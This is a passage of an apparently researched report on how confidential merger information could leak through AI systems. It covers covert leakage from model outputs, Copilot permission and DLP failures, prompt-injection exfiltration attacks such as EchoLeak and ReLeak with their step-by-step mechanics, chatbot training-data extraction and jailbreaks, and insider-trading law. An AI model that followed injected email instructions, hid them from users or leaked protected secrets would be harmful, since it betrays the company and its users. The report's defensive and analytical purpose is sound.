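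A factor of two is plausible for one feature, since the trained model achieved it in the memory test (64% against 32%). At the more cautious setting, the factor was about 5.8, which would raise a 5% probability to about 23%, but the trader would see that signal in only 14% of cases where there was a deal. The trader also has to count missing features. At rates of 64% and 32%, one missing feature lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.7%. A trader who looks for 50 features and counts only the five that suggest a deal would therefore be wrong to multiply the odds by 32.

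Real answers are also not independent. The simple multiplication works only if seeing one feature doesn't make the others more likely, both among companies with a deal and among those without one. Alder's answers may draw on the same documents. If its public strategy paper discusses consolidation in the industry, the software may retrieve that paper for all five questions, and all five answers may read like hints of a takeover when there is no deal. The model may also tend to describe small companies as takeover targets. Asking about similar companies would reveal this tendency but would not correct for the effect of Alder's own documents.

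The correct calculation compares each feature's probability given the features already seen. For two features, with D for a deal and N for no deal, the odds change by

P(f₁ | D) / P(f₁ | N) × P(f₂ | f₁, D) / P(f₂ | f₁, N)

and each further feature adds another ratio of the same kind. If the first feature doubles the odds but each of the next four multiplies them by only 1.2, the probability of a deal is about 18%. If the five features always appear together, it stays at 9.5%.

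Repeated answers were more useful in the PIN experiment because everything in the prompt except the PIN stayed the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues recovered none of 12 PINs from up to three lists each, but half of them from 20 lists each. They then recovered 24 of 50 new PINs from about 20 lists each, even after discarding any list that contained the PIN or a near copy. The attacker also knew the rest of the prompt, or something close to it, while a trader would not know what else was in Alder's prompt. Whether a trader may lawfully act on such an inference is a separate question.

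### What the attacker needs

The number decoder works only if the attacker knows the form and length of the secret. It produces a fixed number of digits, so a decoder for two-digit numbers could output "42" but not "$42.50". It would also output two digits for a company with no deal.

The model must also treat the value as something to protect. Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret from an explicit "secret code" instruction to one line of a memory file, among several other numbers. Exact recovery, which would be 1% by chance, fell from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus, but stayed at 54% or higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A standing instruction never to discuss the $42 offer is therefore closer to the riskiest version of the experiment than a retrieved memo full of figures is.

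Training the decoder in advance is affordable. At August 2026 prices, the answers needed for the four-digit attack on Opus cost about $5,000, which a trader could recover by buying just over 400 Alder shares at $30 and selling them at $42. The training queries would go to the public model, not to Alder's chatbot, so only the model's provider would see them. Inventing realistic examples would be harder. To detect a deal, the attacker would need answers from prompts with and without a merger memo, and those prompts would have to be similar enough to Alder's for the decoder to work on the real chatbot. Neither study tried this with company documents.

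An attacker may be able to cause a leak deliberately instead of relying on accidental signals. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that someone who could message a personal agent could make it pass on a protected identity number in a disguised form.

Newer models have replaced many of those in the two studies, and in May 2026 xAI retired both Grok models used in the number experiment. A limited search of preprints found no repeat of either experiment on the frontier models released since. The closest follow-up, by Bhardwaj and colleagues in November 2026, used small open models. The results of a retest are hard to predict. In the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think, channel entropy fell from 2.91 bits to 1.37 as its developers trained it further, so better training may increase leakage. But Grok 4.1 Fast leaked much less than the older Grok 4.

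## Microsoft 365 Copilot: leaks through permissions, labels and hostile email

At a company with a workplace assistant, an employee might learn of a deal by asking an ordinary question, whereas working it out from a model's choice of words takes skill and money. Microsoft 365 Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office software. It had about 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Its known problems include files that too many employees can open, a fault that let it summarize emails labelled confidential, and hostile emails that could make it send data out of the company.

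### How Copilot finds a file

Copilot is a retrieval system. Microsoft indexes a company's data by wording and meaning. Copilot also uses Microsoft Graph, a service that records how the company's files, messages and people are related.

Microsoft says that Copilot shows users only the company data they already have permission to view. It relies on the same access controls as the rest of Microsoft 365, so it does not separately check whether an employee needs a file for their work.

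Companies can tag files and emails with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". Depending on how the company has set it up, a label may also limit what each reader can do with a file. According to Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, Copilot can use a file protected this way only if the employee has the right to copy text from it. If a director may read the Alder merger memo but not copy from it, Copilot should not be able to summarize it for them.

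A company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. Office365ITPros tested one with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. The tester learned nothing because he had written the email. But if an Alder employee had access to a deal file by mistake and asked about "Project Birch", the same reply would confirm that a confidential project of that name existed.

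Labels may also restrict Copilot less than an administrator expects. *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails* quotes Microsoft documentation describing one kind of exclusion that keeps labelled content from Copilot in certain Office apps but leaves it available to Copilot "for other scenarios".

Memorization is less of a concern with Copilot than with a fine-tuned model. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the company does not train the underlying models on Copilot Chat prompts and responses.

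### Files that too many employees can open

Copilot's permission check can't correct permissions that were set wrongly. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk for companies that adopt Copilot. It gives the example of a SharePoint site (a shared online space for a team's files) that contains personnel documents and that someone has opened to "Everyone except external users". The mistake might go unnoticed as long as employees had to find the site themselves. Copilot gives nobody new access, but it can bring up the documents when someone asks a question that matches them.

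John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists common causes, including public links, sites shared with the whole company and group access that nobody has reviewed in years.

Suppose Alder has 3,000 employees and someone on the deal team saves the merger memo to a site that all of them can open. If each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it before the announcement, the expected number of readers is 0.3, and there is about a 26% chance that at least one person finds it. If Copilot raises each employee's chance to one in 100, the expected number is 30. These figures are invented, but they show how Copilot can turn a fairly harmless permission error into a serious one without giving anyone new access.

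Copilot can reveal secrets to an employee who isn't looking for them. Microsoft has given the example of someone who asks about the company's structure and receives confidential details of a coming reorganization. At Alder, Copilot could likewise retrieve the merger memo to answer "Who will run our division next year?" An administrator can hide a whole site from Copilot, but anyone with permission could still open the memo directly.

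There is little public evidence of actual leaks. Microsoft's reorganization example is hypothetical, and the video John describes, in which Copilot reveals to an employee that she is about to lose her job, is a comedy sketch. John also quotes Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, who says his company has seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing "material information" to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells software for monitoring such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Bargury named no company, did not limit the claim to Copilot, and may not have meant "material" in the securities-law sense.

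Still, the lack of named cases is little guide to how often this happens. Copilot can cause such a leak while working exactly as designed, and a company that discovers one has little reason to publicize it. In the cases Bargury describes, the information reached insiders who should not have seen it, and he mentions no outsiders.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarized

On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was using emails that their data loss prevention (DLP) policies should have blocked. In a February 3 service advisory (CW1226324) quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

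By February 10, Microsoft was rolling out a fix and expected to finish by February 24. The Project Bunny test took place after the fix had reached the tester's account, so it shows how the policy is supposed to work. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder was an obvious one for Microsoft to test before release.

TechInformed reports that public copies of the advisory omit when the defect began, how many organizations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. At least 20 days passed between the first customer reports and the February 10 update, more than twice as long as Alder has left to keep its secret.

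Microsoft says that no data leaked to external users and that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see, according to GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft*. This is plausible because both folders contain the user's own messages. The fault occurred in a deployed product, but there is no public evidence that anyone, inside or outside a company, learned a secret from it.

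It could still have contributed to a leak if someone passed on a Copilot draft without noticing a secret in it. The Sent Items folder of Alder's finance chief would contain her replies to the bankers, probably with earlier messages quoted underneath. Without a working DLP policy, if she asked Copilot to summarize her week for her department, the summary could mention the merger.

### Emails that could send data out

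The third problem could have exposed information to someone with no account at the company. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. It used prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the main steps:

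1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like normal business correspondence, so it gets past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and the software retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email and adds an image link to its answer, with confidential text hidden in the link's address.
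4. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. The request goes through a trusted Microsoft service and carries the text to the attacker's server.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The attack works only if the employee asks Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the hostile email.

Permissions offered limited protection because Copilot searched with the employee's access. To get the Alder memo, an attacker would normally have had to email one of the six people allowed to open the merger folder. If someone had also saved a copy of the memo to a site open to the whole company, an email to any of the 3,000 employees might have been enough.

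Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found related problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft finished the fix on its own servers that month, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim Security published its findings on June 11. The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity (*Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

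Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that its customers were unaffected. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and no company is known to have lost data through it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a commercial product. An actual attack would have been hard for a victim to notice, since the email could include an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, and the image would just look broken.

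Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that agents' basic design flaw is that they process trusted and untrusted data together. Later findings support him. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026. According to The Next Web, a single click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files.

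On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, also found these attacks. The table's dates and routes for ReLeak come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

| Flaw | How data could leave | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
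| EchoLeak | An image that loads automatically | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| ReLeak, code tool | Code that Copilot runs | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | A link inside a document that Copilot creates | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | An image that Microsoft's Bing service fetches | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |

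All three ReLeak attacks began with an email that the victim did not need to open. Cato knows of no affected customers, so these too are demonstrations. Two of the attacks depended on Copilot's ability to create files or run code, which suggests that each new feature needs its own check for ways it could leak data. The image flaw remained open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it, more than nine times Alder's nine days.

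Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces a control that can block the first step by keeping emails from external or untrusted domains out of the material Copilot uses for its answers. A public preview was due to begin in June 2026, with general release planned for June 2027. Asböck (2026) notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that the control is off by default. If Alder turned it on for all outside senders, the deal team could no longer use Copilot to search emails from the company's bankers and lawyers, who also write from outside addresses.

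### Slack AI and McKinsey's Lilli

Slack AI, the search assistant in the chat service Slack, had a problem similar to Copilot's. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could post hidden instructions for the assistant in a public channel. If another user then asked Slack AI about a secret stored in a private channel, the answer could include a link containing that secret. Clicking the link would send the secret to the attacker. Slack said it had fixed the problem and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

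This was also a demonstration, and like EchoLeak, it combined an attacker's text with a victim's private information. But it required a click, and the basic attack required an account in the workspace. A curious Alder employee would already have an account, so the secret could have gone to an insider.

In the February 2026 break-in at McKinsey's Lilli, a researcher from outside the company got into a live system through a database flaw. An attacker who uses such a flaw does not have to trick the model or wait for an employee to ask a question, so better handling of hostile emails would not have prevented the break-in.

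### Why an internal leak is enough

The Alder secret can cause harm even if Copilot reveals it only to employees. An employee outside the deal team who learns of the merger could buy 1,000 shares at $30 and gain $12,000 when the price reaches $42, or tell a friend who buys them. The memo would be non-public even if all 3,000 employees could open it, because investors in general could not.

An overshared file also leaves little doubt that a leak is genuine. An employee who sees the merger in a Copilot answer because of a permission error can usually open the memo and check the price, the date and whether the board has accepted.

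The same error could do more damage at the bank advising Alder, where some employees trade or recommend shares for a living. Banks have legal duties to keep deal information away from those employees, and a site shared too widely could expose it to them even if nobody meant to pass on a tip.

After a suspicious trade, the company could trace the leak through Copilot's logs only if they were reliable. GRIP notes that Copilot had already drawn criticism in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs. If the logs are incomplete, investigators may be unable to tell whether an employee who bought Alder shares had seen the memo or was lucky.

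## Company secrets typed into public chatbots: Amazon, Samsung and after

Alder could not trace a leak through its own logs if an employee had pasted the merger memo into a personal ChatGPT account, because the conversation would be on OpenAI's servers. Amazon and Samsung both faced this problem within months of ChatGPT's release, when employees gave it internal material. There is no public evidence that a stranger obtained any of it through ChatGPT.

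### Amazon's "closely matches"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks, Amazon employees were asking in an internal Slack channel whether they could use it at work. According to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023), a senior company lawyer told them not to give it anything confidential, including code they were working on. She warned that OpenAI might train a later version on what they typed, and said she had "already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

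The quoted message doesn't include an example of a matching answer, identify the material it matched, or show that the material was secret. Amazon publishes a lot of code and technical documentation, and ChatGPT had probably been trained on some of it.

The resemblance could also have come from the employees' own prompts. Slack messages seen by Business Insider show that some employees were asking ChatGPT to improve internal code. Someone who pastes in Amazon's code and asks for a better version will get back very similar code, even if the model never trained on the original.

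ChatGPT probably hadn't learned the material from other employees' chats. The product was weeks old, and its model's training data mostly ended in 2021. OpenAI would have had to collect the chats, train on them and release the updated model almost immediately.

Amazon later repeated the warning in an email, quoted by HR Grapevine (2024), that told staff not to share confidential data with outside AI tools. The email defines confidential data as generally anything not publicly available, which would cover material nonpublic information (MNPI).

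### Samsung's three uploads

There is better evidence of what Samsung employees typed in. The company's semiconductor division began allowing ChatGPT on March 11, 2023. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported three incidents there in less than 20 days:

- An employee pasted in faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data about chip-making equipment, and asked for a fix.
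- Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and measuring yield, and asked ChatGPT to optimize it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a phone, converted the recording to text with another app and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

Jeong says this material became training data for OpenAI. Employees did submit it, and OpenAI could train on chats at the time, but whether it trained on these chats is unknown. The meeting notes are the closest parallel to inside information, although Jeong did not report what the meeting was about.

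Samsung told employees that it could not retrieve data from an outside server. It also limited each question to 1,024 bytes. The limit makes it awkward to paste in source code, but it does not block a short secret such as "Alder has agreed to be bought at $42 a share", which takes only 44 bytes.

At the start of May, Samsung banned such tools in one of its largest divisions. According to The Japan Times (2023), an internal memo gave possible disclosure to other users as one reason, but did not describe any such disclosure. Samsung then confirmed a ban in its mobile and appliances division after "misuse", according to Channels TV (2023). Jeong had written that all three uploads happened in the semiconductor division and that the mobile division still prohibited ChatGPT. Either there was further misuse or the reports confused the two divisions.

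### Which products train on conversations

Whether a provider may train on an employee's upload now depends mainly on the type of account. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The table shows four providers' terms from 2025 and 2026.

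| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on chats unless the user opts out | No training by default |
| Anthropic | May train on chats if the user's setting allows it | Separate commercial terms |
| Google | Trains on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on | No training without the customer's permission |
| Microsoft | May train on Copilot chats unless the user opts out | No training of foundation models on Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts or responses |

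According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for its paid personal plans, Plus and Pro, as well as its free plan.

Anthropic presents its 2025 change to how it trains on users' chats as giving users a choice. Wheeler describes it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) as a move from training only on chats that users had volunteered to training on chats unless users object. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that consumers still controlled the setting in July 2026.

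An opt-out can also have exceptions. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying guidance, a user who turns off Keep Activity but then sends feedback may also send the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files. Google can use this material to develop its models. An Alder lawyer who rated a summary of the merger agreement could share the agreement without meaning to. Google does not train the models behind its Workspace business products on feedback from their users.

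Human reviewers are a more immediate risk than training, because a reviewer who opened the Alder memo would learn the price before any model had trained on it. Google has people, including outside contractors, read some consumer chats, and it warns users not to enter confidential information. It disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors see them, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. OpenAI also lets authorized staff and contractors read chats for certain purposes. It controls their access and holds contractors to confidentiality obligations.

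### How often employees paste in confidential text

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell protection against the problem. *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26* (2025), from the security company CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, is based on a survey of 2,521 adults in seven countries. In it, 43% of workers admitted sharing sensitive work information, such as internal documents and financial data, with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Workers were asked whether they had ever done this, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it daily.

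Monitoring software gives a better idea of how often this happens. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) draws on data from the company's own customers in the US and UK. Harmonic's software detected 579,113 pieces of sensitive data in about 22.5 million prompts and uploads, or roughly one for every 39. Of these, 72,723 concerned mergers and acquisitions, about one for every 309 prompts and uploads, and another 45,080 were financial projections.

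Some of the deals may have been public, and the totals include data sent to approved products such as Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, so not all of this was MNPI sent to an unapproved chatbot. Free personal accounts received 16.9% of all the sensitive data. If the share was the same for merger data, about 12,300 pieces of it went to such accounts in a year. Files appear to be riskier than typed prompts. Harmonic Security's *Over a Quarter (26%) of Uploads to GenAI Tools Contain Sensitive Data* reports that 26.4% of file uploads between July and September 2025 contained sensitive data.

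In May 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security, published figures from its own customers. According to PPC Land, 6.48% of workplace AI conversations contained sensitive data. Financial data appeared in 0.96%, but that category includes payroll details, card numbers and forecasts. LayerX also found that 47.11% of conversations ran through personal accounts. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14.39% were on personal licences. Together, about 55% of all conversations probably fell under personal terms. An Alder employee could log in to ChatGPT with an Alder address and wrongly assume the company's contract applied.

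These rates can't be combined because one counts people, another counts pieces of data and the third counts conversations. All three suggest that employees at a large company will sometimes paste deal documents into a chatbot, and many will use accounts under personal terms of service.

### Extraction from commercial chatbots

In the 2023 Business Insider report, the linguist Emily Bender asked whether, after months of widespread use, people could extract private company information from ChatGPT with clever prompts. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT could reveal training text when asked to repeat a single word forever. After a while it switched to other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries.

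The researchers confirmed that ChatGPT's passages were training text by finding matches in a large collection of public web text. If ChatGPT had produced a company's private memo, they would have found no match for it. The experiment therefore shows that a commercial chatbot can reproduce training text, but it can't show whether any of that text came from users' chats.

More recently, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4.0%, even with a jailbreak. Newer models have since replaced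 all four.

Other claims of extraction are less reliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes an experiment that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned commercial models. The researchers prompted each model with detailed summaries of short excerpts, generated 100 answers per excerpt, and counted any run of five words that matched text anywhere in the book. Cooper argues that such short matches can be coincidences or come from words in the summary. The usual minimum for a claim of extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

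Cooper also objects that the researchers did not run the same procedure on books the models could not have seen, which would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. One result suggests that short matches can add up to a large score. GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on synthetic stories, scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest continuous match was 18 words. Cooper accepts that models memorize books, and co-wrote the study that extracted books from commercial chatbots.

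The evidence from Amazon would fail the same tests. Nobody outside Amazon knows how long the matches were, whether an employee's prompt had supplied the words, or how often ChatGPT produced similar text for other companies.

Alder's secret, "The board has accepted $42 a share," is seven words long, which is too short to meet the standard. If a model leaked it, no researcher could prove from that phrase alone that the model had memorized it. A trader would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as comparisons with similar companies.

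### A famous book and a memo uploaded once

A popular novel is much easier for a model to memorize than a private memo. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, so a model may train on the same sentences many times. An attacker also knows how the book begins and can prompt the model with those words to extract the rest. The Alder memo may have entered the provider's data only once, and a stranger doesn't know its opening words.

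In the Enron experiment, models revealed many phone numbers that appeared in only one email, but the models were small and trained on only about 16,500 emails. If a commercial model trains on 10 trillion tokens and the memo has 5,000, the memo is one part in two billion of the training data.

That ratio may overstate how safe the memo is. Providers can use chats in a later training stage that has far less data, so each chat has more influence. They disclose little about how they do this. Several Alder employees and the company's bankers and lawyers might also upload versions of the memo. Still, no public case shows a commercial chatbot recalling a private document that someone uploaded only once.

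A company could test the risk directly by having staff type unique invented facts into personal accounts with training allowed, then ask each new model about them. Staff would also need to ask about similar facts they had never typed in, to see how often the model guessed correctly. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a commercial chatbot.

### The nine-day limit

Even if a model could memorize the memo from one upload, the provider would probably not release that model within Alder's nine days. A model released after the announcement might be able to describe the deal, but the deal would already be public. Its description would also be poor evidence that it had memorized the upload, because the training data would include press reports about the sale too.

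The risk is greater for secrets that stay valuable longer. A company usually keeps its quarterly results secret for only a few weeks, while Samsung's equipment code might stay valuable for years. Secrets about a failed deal can also last longer than those about a successful one. If the sale of Alder collapsed before anyone announced it, the board's willingness to accept $42 could still matter to investors a year later.

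### Reports of seeing another company's merger papers

Some users believe they have seen another company's secrets. *Be careful with the documents you upload to ChatGPT*, a post on a forum for software testers, repeats a story from LinkedIn about a user who uploaded a PDF to ChatGPT, asked several questions and then told it to go back to the report. The answer contained names and personal stories from an unfamiliar document. When the user asked where these came from, ChatGPT generated an admission of error and what looked like confidential details from an unknown company's merger papers.

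The story is unverified because it is second-hand and the post does not name the company or include the papers. There are several possible explanations other than a model recalling someone's upload.

The model may have made the documents up. If the software had dropped the PDF from the context window, the model would no longer have had the report and could have written a plausible substitute. Another forum user replied that ChatGPT had reportedly said the documents weren't real, but noted that this could also be false. A model's explanation of where its text came from is weak evidence either way. The documents could also have been genuine but public, since listed US companies file merger agreements with the SEC.

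A software fault might also have mixed up two accounts. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug in an open-source library showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible in some cases. Such a fault could reveal the Alder deal within minutes, even if it exposed only a title like "Alder sale at $42." To explain the LinkedIn story, though, a fault would have had to expose two unrelated documents in a single conversation.

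Finally, someone may have made a conversation public. In 2025, search engines indexed thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through links and marked as discoverable. OpenAI removed the discoverability option that summer. If an Alder employee shared a summary of the memo this way, it could have appeared in search results for the company's name, including those retrieved by a chatbot with web search.

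The user could have narrowed down these explanations by checking whether the company and the deal existed, then searching the web for distinctive phrases. Asking the same question in a new conversation might also have helped, because a model that had memorized the papers could repeat the same details. Invented details would probably change, and a brief mix-up between accounts would be unlikely to recur.

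## Dirks v. SEC applied to a company whose model leaks

If a stranger learns of the Alder deal from a chatbot, buys shares at $30 and sells them at $42, investigators will look for a tipper. Under current US law there may not be one. A tipper has to break a duty, gain personally from the disclosure and act with scienter. An unintended leak will usually bring no personal gain and often involves no scienter. No AI case had been reported as of July 2026, so a court would have to reason from cases about people.

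### The analyst who exposed a fraud

The leading case on tipping is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983). Raymond Dirks worked for a New York broker-dealer, where he analysed insurance company shares for large investors. In March 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurer Equity Funding, told him that the company had vastly overstated its assets through fraud. Dirks went to Los Angeles to investigate, and some of the company's employees confirmed the allegation.

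Dirks discussed what he had heard with clients, and five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities. He also urged a Wall Street Journal reporter to publish the allegations. The reporter doubted that so large a fraud could have gone unnoticed and feared a libel claim. Within two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15.

The SEC censured Dirks under Rule 10b-5, its main anti-fraud rule, arguing that anyone who knowingly receives inside information from an insider must either publish it or refrain from trading. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that a duty to other investors comes from a relationship of trust, not from merely having inside information, and that Dirks had no such relationship with Equity Funding's shareholders. A tippee takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke it by disclosing the information,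 and the tippee knows or should know that.

Under the Court's test, a disclosure breaks the duty if "the insider personally will benefit, directly or indirectly, from his disclosure". A benefit could be money, or a better reputation that leads to higher earnings later. A court can infer one from a relationship that suggests an exchange of favours, or from an intention to benefit a particular recipient. A gift of information to a relative or friend who trades also counts. Secrist wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing, so he did not break his duty, and Dirks therefore did not inherit it.

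The Court also gave honest mistakes as a reason to look at the purpose of a disclosure, since company officials may wrongly believe that information is already public or too minor to move the price. The same reasoning seems to apply to an employee who saves the merger memo in the wrong folder, although that mistake is about who can read the memo.

### Duties to the source, gifts and overheard remarks

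*Dirks* concerned duties to a company's own shareholders. In *U.S. v. O'Hagan* (1997), a law firm partner made more than $4.3 million by trading in Pillsbury, a food company that his firm's client planned to bid for. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client, the sources of the information, by pretending to be loyal while secretly using the information for himself. This theory requires deception, so he would not have been liable under it if he had told both of them that he planned to trade.

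Alder's secret includes the buyer's plans. If Alder has promised the buyer confidentiality, its staff may owe a duty to the buyer as well as to Alder's shareholders.

*O'Hagan* also upheld Rule 14e-3, which applies when a bidder makes a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. The rule bars people from trading on inside information about the offer if they know or should know that the information came from an insider at the bidder or the target, or from someone working for either. It does not require a breach of duty, so if Alder's buyer plans a tender offer, the trader could be liable even if nobody at Alder did anything wrong. The rule would not apply to a merger that shareholders approve by vote.

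In *Salman v. United States* (2016), Maher Kara, an investment banker at Citigroup, gave information about deals to his brother Michael, who passed it to Bassam Salman, a relative by marriage. Salman argued that Maher had received no money or property in return. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a gift of information to a trading relative was a sufficient benefit. According to Vedder Price's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Insider Trading Conviction*, the Court expressly limited this holding to gifts to a trading relative or friend. Bainbridge (2016), in *Featured Expert Contributor*, adds that the brief opinion left several harder questions open. A chatbot's answer to an unknown visitor does not closely resemble a gift between brothers.

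*SEC v. Obus* (2012) deals with the tipper's state of mind. The SEC alleged that an employee of the lender GE Capital had told a college friend at a hedge fund about the planned purchase of SunSource, and that the fund then bought SunSource shares. The employee said he had only been asking about SunSource's management as part of his job. A trial judge ruled for the defendants, but the federal appeals court in New York revived the case. A jury cleared all the defendants in 2014.

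The appeals court held that a tipper is liable only if they disclosed the information deliberately or recklessly, not just negligently. The tipper must also know, or be reckless in not knowing, that the information is material and non-public and that disclosing it would breach a duty. Michael and colleagues cite the case for the point that a tipper need not know the precise legal nature of the breach, but must understand that the disclosure violates a confidence.

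The older case closest to an unwitting leak is *SEC v. Switzer* (1984), from a federal trial court in Oklahoma. Barry Switzer, a college football coach, was lying on the bleachers at a track meet when he overheard an oil executive, George Platt, talking to his wife. Platt was telling her about a business trip so that they could arrange child care, and he mentioned that a company called Phoenix Resources might be liquidated. He did not know Switzer was listening. Switzer bought Phoenix shares and told friends, who also bought some. The court found that Platt had gained nothing and broken no duty, so Switzer and his friends had inherited no duty from him.

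Alder's lawyers would cite *Switzer*, but one trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and the facts differ. Platt did not invite strangers to listen, whereas Alder put its chatbot on a website to answer their questions. Platt also spoke only once, while the chatbot can reveal the secret to every visitor who asks for as long as the memo stays in its document store.

### Four possible tippers

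The table applies the requirements to an accidental leak from Alder's chatbot.

| Candidate | Duty | Personal benefit | Scienter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | None, because it is not a legal person | None, because it cannot own anything | None that current law recognizes |
| The employee who loaded the files | Yes, to Alder and probably its shareholders | Usually none | Only if the employee knew of the risk or was reckless |
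| The deployer, Alder | Probably to shareholders, and perhaps to the buyer | Disputed if it charges for access | Depends on what its staff knew |
| The provider | Perhaps, depending on the contract | Unlikely from any one leak | Unlikely unless its staff saw the files or knew of the leak |

The model is the easiest to rule out, because Rule 10b-5 applies to "any person" and a court would probably treat the software as a tool that people used. Michael and colleagues write that the SEC doesn't need to attribute intent to the model, because it can examine the people who designed it, supervised it or gave access to it.

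The employee's purpose matters most. An engineer who connects the chatbot to a shared folder to improve its answers gains nothing from a leak. But if she adds the merger memo so that her brother can ask about it, she has made the kind of gift that *Salman* covers. Sending the tip through software is unlikely to protect her, because Rule 10b-5 applies to people who act "directly or indirectly".

The deployer is harder to fit into the older cases, because the insiders in *Dirks* are people, such as officers and directors. But courts have also applied the duty to companies that deal in their own shares, as a federal appeals court did in *Shaw v. Digital Equipment* (1996). A court could probably treat Alder as a tipper too. The theory in *O'Hagan* fits less well, because it concerns stolen information and the secret is Alder's own. Alder could still deceive the buyer, though, by promising confidentiality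 and then selling access to the deal files.

A provider that hosts Alder's model under a confidentiality agreement might owe a duty to Alder's shareholders under a footnote in *Dirks*. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote there that lawyers, accountants and consultants may owe such a duty if a company gives them information solely for its own purposes and expects them to keep it confidential.

Another footnote supports the opposite view. It describes *Walton v. Morgan Stanley* (1980), in which an investment bank received confidential information about a takeover target while negotiating for a client. The client dropped the bid, and the bank allegedly traded the target's shares on the information. An appeals court found no fiduciary relationship and no basis for liability. A provider that sells the same service to thousands of companies on standard terms may look more like that bank than like Alder's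 lawyer. But if one of the provider's engineers read the memo in Alder's logs and secretly bought shares, the engineer's position would be close to O'Hagan's.

### Careless loading

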